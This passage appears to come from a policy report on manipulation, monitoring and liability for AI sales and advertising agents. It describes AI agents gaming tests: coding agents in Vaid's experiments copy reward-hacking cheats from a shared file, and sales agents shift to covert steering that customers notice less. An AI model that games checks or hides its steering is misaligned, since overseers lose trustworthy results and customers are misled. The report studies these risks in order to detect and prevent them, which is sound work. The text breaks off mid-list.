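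Covert persuasion had a much smaller effect in a longer trial. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

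One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who heard the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark may be less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so the covert campaign had a commercial cost.

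The shortage of openings matters much less in a shop, because a customer who asks which boots to buy has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested this situation with 2,012 people who chose a free e-book. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
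| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Hiding the sales goal made the chatbot less persuasive, as in the political trial, but it still steered far more people than the search page did. The steering also became harder to spot, with a measure of how well participants identified the promoted books falling from 17.9 to 9.5 percent. So if a company penalizes an agent for obvious pressure, the agent may switch to steering that fewer customers notice but that still sells.

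These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary shopping, since people have little reason to resist a suggestion when the book is free and they would be happy with any of several. The effect was far smaller when Tannenbaum tested the sales agent Javo on real websites, where it raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent.

### Legal tests for pressure

Three existing legal tests could reach a sale that involves no false claim. Each has a gap that the lonely customer's case makes visible.

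| Test | What an authority must show | How the sale to the widower might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness, under the US FTC Act | A substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | He could have closed the chat |
| Aggressive practices, under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs free choice and leads to a different decision | The shop may have had no position of power over him |
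| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A prohibited technique that materially distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | An unwanted $120 purchase is probably too small a harm |

ICLE, a research center that applies economics to law, sets out the three parts of the US test in its comments on a recent FTC proposal. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury, but emotional harm usually isn't enough. As an example of coercion, the statement describes a repairer who takes a home appliance apart and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract.

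Pressure without deception is harder to prosecute, according to Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?*, although some experts think the unfairness test can cover it. Strahilevitz told the site, "'Unfair' has a lot of wiggle room in it." That flexibility helps regulators respond to new tactics but gives companies little guidance on what their agents may do.

The EU directive is more specific. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers its timing, location and persistence, and whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including falsely saying that an offer will end very soon, making persistent unwanted approaches by email or other remote media, and telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. An agent that learned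 to plead for an employee's job would break this last rule even if the job really were at risk.

The rule on misfortune applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. A human salesperson who hears about a death is clearly aware of it, but it is less clear whether a shop is aware of something that only its software has read or inferred. A shop that logs such inferences would find it harder to deny knowing about them, so a careless company has a reason not to check what its software infers.

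Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, though grief may not fit any of these categories. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to, which matters for agents trained on sales.

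The harm threshold excludes far more cases. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An agent that talked a confused pensioner out of her savings could well break Article 5, but one that pushed 100,000 people into small purchases they regretted might not, even though the total loss would be much larger.

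The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. The European Commission has said it wants to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization, and it scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet bind anyone.

### A hidden aim to sell

As Lachman (2026) notes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, people know that a billboard or a used-car salesman's pitch is meant to get their money. A chatbot's pitch can be much harder to recognize. People who ask a shop's AI assistant about boots expect it to favor the shop's own stock, but they expect a general assistant to look for the best boots. An undisclosed payment to favor one brand would violate that expectation even if every sentence in the general assistant's answer were true.

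On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could cover the general assistant. The agency believes companies are likely to deceive people if they steer an AI system toward "unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The proposal does not cover ordinary mistakes caused by a model's limits. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be sufficient, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

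The proposal follows President Trump's order that the FTC address state laws requiring changes to AI outputs. Its examples concern politics rather than selling, such as a model trained to correct "historical injustices". But according to Inside Privacy's summary, the theory covers ideological "or other objectives". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) suggests that it could apply to any AI marketing tool whose real priorities differ from what its maker advertises.

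The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still a proposal. Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and its Federal Register entry gives no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law.

Critics object to the FTC's proposed policy statement on several grounds. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, and that the FTC is wrong to infer an industry-wide promise from them. Sayyed adds that the principle must apply to all undisclosed steering or none, whatever its politics, and only where there is evidence of what consumers expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares the proposal to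 a rule that would make newspapers carry a disclaimer if the government thought them biased. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state AI law, and that the FTC can't override such laws with a policy statement.

Most of these objections have less force when the hidden goal is a sale. TechFreedom (2026) quotes a definition of commercial speech as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction." A plain sales pitch fits that definition, so it gets only the weaker protection of *Central Hudson*. Public Knowledge and its co-signers accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims and billing. Sayyed would confine the theory to facts that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, and a payment to favor one brand is a fact of that kind. The hard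 case is an answer that mixes real advice about a hiking route with a paid recommendation, because courts may treat the advice as fully protected speech.

The ordinary law of deception already covers some cases. For example, OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is an objective claim, so that law would apply if the statement were false.

Disclosure may do little to reduce this influence. In the book experiment, participants got a warning before they started and saw a label on each sponsored book, which is more disclosure than most shoppers get. Even so, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without disclosure, and the difference could be due to chance. A company could therefore meet the FTC's disclosure standard and still influence shoppers almost as much.

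### Checks a company can run

A ban on specific tactics is easier to enforce than a general instruction not to manipulate. The boot maker could forbid its agent from mentioning anyone's job or feelings as a reason to buy, praising a customer for choosing the expensive model, or recommending a product in reply to a message about grief, illness or debt. The agent could be allowed to display scarcity notices and deadlines only if they came from the stock and pricing systems. The boot maker would have to keep adding to the list because, like Wei and colleagues' penalty on coercive tactics, it covers only what someone thought to forbid.

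Limiting the personal data an agent can use prevents some manipulative tactics. The agent needs a customer's shoe size, budget and planned use, but not guesses about their mood, health or loneliness. Without a record of a customer's past bad nights, it can't use them to time a pitch. Some of this information will still come up in conversation, so the company should test how the agent reacts to it. It can run pairs of simulated conversations that differ only in one sad sentence and compare how often the agent makes a pitch. About 170 conversations of each kind are enough to detect a rise in the pitch rate from 40 to 55 percent.

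When a customer says "No thanks" or "I'll think about it," the agent should switch to answering questions and recommend nothing more until the customer asks. Separate software has to enforce this, because rewarding the agent for sales encourages it to ask again if second attempts sometimes work. The company can also ask customers how free they felt to refuse, on a seven-point scale, as Luguri and Strahilevitz asked their participants. It should ask people who declined as well as buyers.

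A cap on message length would give customers more time to think. In the debating experiments, such a cap removed the model's advantage over trained humans, but people said they had learned less. A shop might therefore keep the agent's unprompted recommendations short and let it answer direct questions in full.

To measure regret, the company can send a random share of visitors to a plain product page with no agent and compare returns. Suppose 20,000 people see each version:

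| Version | Sales | Returns | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Sales agent | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

The overall return rate rises by only 5.5 points, which could look like a reasonable price for 200 more sales. The relevant figure is the return rate among those additional sales:

(180 − 100) / (1,000 − 800) = 40 percent

Buyers returned the boots in two in five of the agent's extra sales, compared with one in eight sales from the plain page. The company can calculate the same figure from a survey that asks buyers a month later whether they would make the purchase again. The survey would also count people who regret buying but don't bother to return the boots. For subscriptions, low use is another warning sign. The Amazon settlement gave automatic refunds to certain customers who had signed up through the disputed screens and then hardly used Prime's benefits.

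Regret can't reveal steering that customers never notice. After the book experiment, the researchers told participants which books they had promoted and let them swap their book for $1. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion, from roughly a third. To find hidden steering, the company has to compare the agent with a version that has no sales goal. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in this way:

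influence = chance that a product is chosen with the intervention − chance without it

The boot maker can put the same 1,000 customer questions to its live agent and to a copy told only to find the best match. If the live agent recommends the most expensive boots in 45 percent of cases and the copy does so in 20 percent, the sales goal accounts for the 25-point difference. Someone then has to read a sample of the conversations in which the two recommended different boots and judge whether the customer got a good reason for the more expensive pair.

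## Monitoring an agent that keeps changing its ads

When a company compares the live agent with a copy that has no sales goal, it learns only how the agent behaves that day. Every test and approval before launch has the same limit, because the agent's ads can be quite different a week later.

### Why an approval goes out of date

Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 variations for the boot maker and misses an unsupported claim in 20 of them. While traffic is spread evenly, about 2 percent of impressions show such a claim. The ads stay the same, but the bandit then moves 60 percent of the traffic to the ten best sellers, which include three of the 20 bad ads. If the ten share that traffic equally and the other 990 share the rest, nearly 19 percent of impressions now show an unsupported claim.

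The wording of the ads changes too, as Google's text customization refreshes them at least every 48 hours. According to Rijo's *The week AI agents got the ad account* (2026), agents gained write access to live ad campaigns in late August 2026, so an agent can alter an ad after a person has approved it.

An ad can also become false while its text stays the same. "Yours for $120" is wrong once the price rises to $135, and the evidence for "Dry feet in light rain" no longer applies if the supplier changes the stitching. A company that retests its agent only after a change to the model, reward or instructions would miss both problems.

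### What to record for each ad

To investigate a complaint about a headline that ran for six hours, the company needs to know exactly what the customer saw, so it has to save a record when the ad appears.

| Record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer saw | Headline, picture, price and linked page | Whether the ad was true at that moment |
| Audience and trigger | Adults in Leeds who searched for "boots for wet weather" | Whether the agent aimed the ad at people it could harm |
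| Versions | The model, its instructions and the claims register | Which other ads came from the same set-up |
| Reward at the time | Conversion rate of 4.6 percent, up from 4 | What the agent was learning to repeat |
| Evidence relied on | Register entry for light rain | Whether the company had evidence before the ad ran |
| Approval | The screener's version and the reviewer's name | Which check failed |

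What triggers an ad matters because harmless text can reach the wrong person. In October 2026 the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, ruled against a search ad for betting sites that had appeared after a search for "self exclusion bookies" (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Optival Self-Exclusion Search Ad*). Self-exclusion schemes let people bar themselves from gambling, so the search suggested that the person had good reason to avoid it. The ASA objected to the targeting, which a reviewer who read only the text could have missed.

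The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has been asking companies how they keep such records. Its call for evidence on AI agents ran from October 8 to November 20, 2026. The call is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

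Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests from the ICO, under six themes, in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Transparency has the most, with eight, which cover summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. Under data security, the ICO asks about structured logs that record which agent took each action, and about records that make tampering evident. It also asks how logging supports decisions that an agent makes in several stages.

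A company can make tampering with the log evident by storing a short code, called a hash, with each entry. Software computes the code from that entry and the previous entry's code, so if anyone changes an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match the log. The company should keep a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach it, or the agent could hide a change by recomputing the codes.

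A firm whose ads come from a platform's agent depends on the platform for much of this record. The ICO advises organizations to get evidence about a supplier's data sources and controls instead of relying on labels or contracts alone. But the ICO is concerned with personal information, so a log could meet its expectations and still omit the evidence for an ad's claim. A detailed log also holds personal information. The boot maker can limit this by recording the type of audience instead of names, and adding an order number only if the person buys.

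### How many ads to check

Nobody can read every entry in the log, so the company checks a random sample. If p is the true share of impressions that break a rule, the chance of finding no violations among n of them is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. It is close to 3 divided by n.

| Impressions checked, with no violations found | 95% upper bound | Time at five minutes each |
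|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

A single violation in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. Finding none doesn't prove that the agent makes no false claims. At a true rate of 0.15 percent, which auditors found in the sales agent Javo's replies, a sample of 300 would contain no violations nearly two times in three. The bound also holds only if reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 80 percent of violations and find none in 300 impressions, the bound rises to about 1.25 percent.

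The company should pick impressions at random to review, because picking ads at random gives a rarely shown ad the same weight as a widely shown one. In the boot maker's case, a random 300 of the 1,000 variations would miss all three widely shown ads with unsupported claims about a third of the time. On average, such samples would put the violation rate at 2 percent. A random 300 impressions would include about 56 with an unsupported claim. They would also take less time to check, about ten hours, because the widely shown ads repeat and the sample would contain only about 123 different ads.

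Apple reviews App Store ads before they run, but the ads it took down for illegal or prohibited content had already received 12,318,874 impressions in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (2026). Apple did not disclose how many ads it removed, so the impressions could have come from a few popular ads or thousands of obscure ones.

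Random impressions can still miss an ad that took off an hour ago. A reviewer should therefore also read all the current best sellers and any ad whose conversion rate has suddenly jumped. These extra checks distort a simple average, so the company has to weight each group by its traffic:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (share of impressions × violation rate)

Suppose the reviewer reads the boot maker's ten best-selling ads and finds three that break the rules, then checks 200 random impressions of the other ads and finds three more violations. The top ten ads account for 60 percent of impressions, so the weighted violation rate is 0.6 × 30 percent + 0.4 × 1.5 percent, or 18.6 percent. Without the weighting, six violations in 210 checks would give a rate of 2.9 percent.

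Sampling has to continue as long as the agent runs. If violations normally appear in 0.5 percent of impressions, the company could investigate whenever a weekly sample of 300 contains five or more. That rule would produce about one false alarm a year. If the rate rose to 3 percent, the rule would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the rise in the first week.

### Warning signs and when to stop

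Sales data can reveal a problem before the next sample. The clearest sign is conversion rising together with refunds or complaints. Buyers normally return one pair of boots in eight, so a headline with 80 sales should lead to about ten returns, and chance would typically shift that number by about three. Eighteen returns would be hard to explain by chance. But the headline has to be shown about 100,000 times to make 80 sales, and the returns take weeks to arrive, so the company also needs earlier signs.

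A new claim in an ad is one reason for a person to review it. Software can compare today's ads with yesterday's and flag new claims before anyone buys. A sudden jump in sales is another reason. If a product usually sells 48 units a day and sells 70 today at the same price, the increase is about three times the normal variation. The agent may have found a better photograph, or it may have promised something the product can't do, so someone should read the ad.

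The company should also check whether any one group of customers is responding unusually. If people over 70 suddenly buy at three times their usual rate, the agent may have started playing on their fear of falling. However, a company that watches 40 groups should expect two of them to look unusual at the 5 percent level by chance. Testing each group at one fortieth of that level, 0.125 percent, keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent.

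It helps to decide what to do about these signs before sales are at stake. The boot maker might start with these rules and adjust them as false alarms come in:

| Response | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the ad | An objective claim with no register entry; sales or returns more than 2.5 standard deviations above normal; one credible report of injury | Software stops the ad at once, and a person reads it within a day |
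| Roll back the agent | The same fault in three ads, or five violations in a weekly sample | The company restores the last version that passed its test |
| Correct what people were told | A claim that was false or unsupported and could have affected a purchase | The company contacts buyers, offers refunds and corrects the product page |

Software can pause ads without waiting for a person, because pausing one ad by mistake does little harm when 999 others are still running. A rollback has to cover the agent's notes and its store of past winning ads as well as the model, or the restored version may repeat the bad claim that prompted the rollback.

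Corrections reach only some of the people who saw the ad. Suppose "Dry feet in any weather" ran for a day and got 40,000 impressions. At the earlier rates, 800 people clicked and 32 bought boots. The firm can email the 32 buyers, and some of the other 768 may come back and see the corrected product page. But the firm can't find most of the 39,200 people who saw the headline and didn't click.

Limiting how many people see an unchecked ad is therefore better than correcting it later. The company could cap each new variation at 5,000 impressions until a reviewer has read it. A false headline would then lead to about four sales before review.

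### When agents share their winning ads

A company with several advertising agents may let them all learn from one library of successful ads. Evidence from programming suggests that such sharing can spread bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete.

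When agents worked alone, only 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' work, where code that passed the tests was labeled as accepted. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after earlier cheats had been caught. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one in the file still cheated. In another experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and 68 percent did so when the file added that auditors had later overturned the approval. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the approval. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent when the file labeled it as accepted.

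In an ad library, a high conversion rate could work like the "accepted" label. If "Dry feet in any weather" is at the top, other agents may conclude that promises of this kind are welcome and make them in different words. A search for the original headline could then miss a version such as "No puddle too deep". In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

The safest course is to check an ad's claims before adding it to the library. Vaid similarly recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If the company finds a false claim later, it should delete the ad instead of marking it as rejected, so that new agents can't see it and copy it. Vaid did not test deletion.

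Agents that have already read the ad may need to start over in a new conversation. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

Advertising agents may be less prone to this because they can sell with honest ads, while the agents in Vaid's experiments faced faulty tests that honest code could not pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company can test its own agents by planting a false "winner" in a test copy of the library and counting how many new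 ads repeat the claim.

### What outsiders can see

The ASA now looks for ads that break its rules rather than only waiting for complaints. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes software that collects influencers' posts and paid ads from social media, search engines and websites. AI models pick out the ads on a given topic and flag likely breaches, and staff decide whether to act.

The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025 (ASA, *2025 objectives and KPIs*), up from 28 million in 2024 (ASA, 2025). It contributed to 36 projects and led to 68 formal rulings, 23 percent of all the rulings the ASA published that year (The Media Leader, *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*, 2026). The ASA's work as a whole, including complaint handling, led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads.

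This monitoring can reveal problems that few people would complain about. The ASA used it to collect 50,000 posts by British influencers. Staff checked a sample of those it flagged as ads and found that 34 percent carried no disclosure, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. In the ASA's alcohol study, 48 percent of the ads for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, even though nearly all the ads in the study appeared to follow the rules. A company that tracks only its overall violation rate could miss a similar cluster of problems in its own ads.

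The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep a public, searchable repository of the ads they run. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that each entry includes who paid, when the ad ran, whom the advertiser targeted and how many people it reached in each member state. Researchers can use the reach figures to focus on the most widely seen ads.

Some repositories have worked badly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its repository lacked transparency and researchers could not access it reliably (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). TikTok has promised to show each ad in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, and to update its repository faster (Pub Affairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). TikTok has two to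 12 months to comply, depending on the commitment.

Even a complete repository has no evidence for an ad's claims and no record of refunds, and its audience data are coarse. TikTok will report the gender, age group and country of the people an ad reached, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TikTok makes ad transparency commitments to comply with EU DSA*. A researcher couldn't tell from those figures that an agent had chosen a frightening statistic to show a woman who had recently fallen.

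Short-lived variations are hard to catch by sampling. Suppose an outside monitor captures one impression in 10,000. It will almost certainly capture an ad with 60,000 impressions, but it has only a 0.25 percent chance of capturing a variation shown only 25 times. If an agent writes 20,000 such variations, the monitor will capture about 50 of them. Each will look too minor to pursue unless someone notices that they all make the same claim.

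Sales conversations are even harder to see. The ASA does not list private chats among the sources it collects, and the EU repositories cover only the ads that platforms display, not conversations on a shop's own website. An investigator can pose as a customer and ask whether the boots are waterproof. But a regulator would need the widower's copy of his conversation, or the company's log, to find out what the agent told him.

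## Deciding who answers for the ads

A regulator that gets the log of a false ad may find that four companies helped produce it. Suppose the boot maker hires an agency, which sets up a campaign on a platform. The platform's agent, using a model licensed from another company, writes "Dry feet in any weather", but the boots leak in standing water. The headline sells 5,000 pairs to people who would not otherwise have bought boots. The boot maker earns $40 per pair after all costs, so the claim brings it $200,000.

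| Company | What it knew or controlled | What it earned |
|---|---|---|
| Boot maker | Had the test that showed the leak; set the goal and the budget | $200,000 |
| Agency | Chose the campaign's settings; could have asked for the test | $6,250, at 10 percent of ad spending |
| Model maker | Trained the model, but knew nothing about the boots | A few dollars |
| Platform | Wrote the headline, chose who saw it and counted the sales | $62,500, at $12.50 of advertising per sale |

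### The advertiser

In the US, an advertiser is liable for a deceptive ad whatever its motive. Sayyed, who objects to much of the FTC's proposed statement on steering, calls this principle well settled. The boot maker therefore gains nothing by showing that its staff never saw the headline. Its managers might benefit, because a court can make a manager pay personally only if that person knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it, and this is harder to prove when nobody read the ad.

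The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the guidance is useful for agents that manage marketing campaigns.

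EU law applies even to a single wrong answer. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company could have engaged in a misleading practice by telling one customer the wrong end date for a bill, even though the error was unintentional and affected only him. A chatbot that wrongly tells one shopper that the boots are safe for wading could also be engaging in a misleading practice.

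In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

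The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada was careless, which regulators enforcing the American or European rules on misleading ads usually don't have to show.

Data protection law works in a similar way. The ICO concluded that an organization remains responsible for personal information when it lets an agent run or optimize a campaign. It expects organizations to understand and oversee the systems they build, buy or use, and to be able to show that they do.

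If advertisers could escape liability by blaming the platform, they would have less reason to check their ads, even though they have the test results. These rules still seem harsh on a company like Bookshop.org, which found that Meta had switched on a feature that changed its ad. But holding the platform responsible as well makes more sense than excusing the advertiser. A contract can settle which of them pays, but a regulator can still act against either.

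### The agency

In the United States, the FTC tells small businesses that an advertising agency's liability for a deceptive ad depends on how far the agency took part in preparing it and whether the agency knew or should have known that the claims were deceptive. An agency can't simply accept the advertiser's assurance that it has evidence for the claims.

The FTC applied similar reasoning to LeadClick, a company that recruited other marketers to promote acai weight-loss products. Some of these marketers used fake news articles, the same kind of ad that Rao studied. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick liable because it knew about the deception and either took part in it or had the authority to control it. LeadClick had to give up $11.9 million.

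The boot maker's agency is a harder case, because it neither wrote nor read the headline. But it chose a setting that let the platform add new claims. A regulator could reasonably argue that an agency that turns on this setting without giving the agent a list of approved claims should have known the ads might mislead. The agency's fee also rises with ad spending, so it profits when a misleading headline sells well enough for the client to increase the budget.

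The EU directive on unfair commercial practices defines a "trader" to include anyone who acts in a trader's name or on its behalf, so an ad agency can count as one.

### The model maker

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes it as one of five cases about companies that, in the FTC's words, used AI to "supercharge deceptive or unfair conduct". The FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could write unlimited reviews without regard to accuracy. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands. The agency also said at the time that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering a service that writes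 reviews or testimonials.

In December 2025 the FTC canceled that settlement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case in 2024, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had since told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- It provides the deceptive marketing material.
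- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that this customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that the complaint fitted none of them. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the user to edit. They quoted Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers" and anything else someone might use to make a false ad. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued against it.

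The comparison with pencils is a good argument against punishing a company for the mere possibility of misuse, but an AI model, unlike a pencil, can make up facts. El and Zou's model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although its instructions didn't include that detail. If a seller published such a detail and it was false, the toolmaker would arguably have provided deceptive marketing material. The canceled case doesn't rule this out, because the commissioners relied on the lack of any allegation that Rytr itself had created such material.

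Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a shift from pursuing the tool's provider to pursuing the people who publish fake reviews. This protects most model makers. A company that licenses out a general model can't know whether the boots in an ad leak. It may know from its own tests that 2 percent of the model's ads are misleading, but the FTC's third situation requires knowledge about a particular customer. A company that also trains the model on a client's sales data and sees the complaints that client receives is less protected.

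The EU's 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product. But it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a disappointing $120 purchase.

### The platform

The platform's main defense in the US is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It does not shield a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Courts in California, where Meta is based, ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the content illegal.

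Judge Richard Seeborg applied that test to AI-written ads in *Bouck v. Meta* on March 24, 2026. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram ads to get people to buy a Chinese penny stock. One ad showed a Bank of America executive, Savita Subramanian, appearing to promote a trading group with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30% to 40%. Investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

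The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes text and generates images. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes a test that influenced the judge. A Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10 percent a week. The tool repeated that offer and added new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Judge Seeborg reasoned that the journalist had not written those words, so they were Meta's. He let the case go ahead without deciding whether Meta was liable.

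The FTC had taken almost the opposite view of Rytr three months earlier, when it regarded the user as the author. The two decisions apply different laws, but a toolmaker can't be sure which view the next court or regulator will take.

On the same day, Seeborg accepted Meta's defense in a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, two financial advisers whose faces scammers had used, alleged that Meta's software had amplified the ads, not that it had written them. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, quotes the judge's view that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own". The two rulings would leave a platform exposed to liability if its agent wrote "Dry feet in any weather", but not if the boot maker wrote it and the platform's bandit sent it 60 percent of the traffic, even though the traffic could do more harm than the wording.

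Seeborg also considered what Meta knew. He said that even "a cursory look" would make someone suspicious of the Subramanian ad. Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed it. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that this penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none, and Goldman thinks when a machine "knows" something needs more careful treatment. They have a point, because a platform might screen less if screening counts as knowledge. But Seeborg relied on how absurd the ads were. Nobody can tell at a glance whether boots leak, so his reasoning would rarely apply to ordinary products.

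Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck* anyway on June 11, 2026, because a federal statute bars most class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had brought their case within that statute by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on July 17. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advisers in *Suddeth* dropped their claims about the ads and now say that the impersonation happened in private WhatsApp groups. The judge later called Meta's arguments for ending that case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

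Those dismissals matter less for boot ads, because boots are not securities. A misled customer could still use the reasoning in the March ruling, though it comes from one trial judge at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other judges. Goldman told American Banker that *Bouck* and an earlier ruling against Meta, *Forrest*, are outliers. When American Banker reported on *Forrest*, the case had already reached the stage where each side must hand over evidence. In the earlier LeadClick case, a federal appeals court also refused Section 230 protection to a company that had helped develop other people's deceptive ads.

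Two other developments make it easier to sue a platform:

- On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, criticize the ruling because the law's main value was in ending weak cases early.
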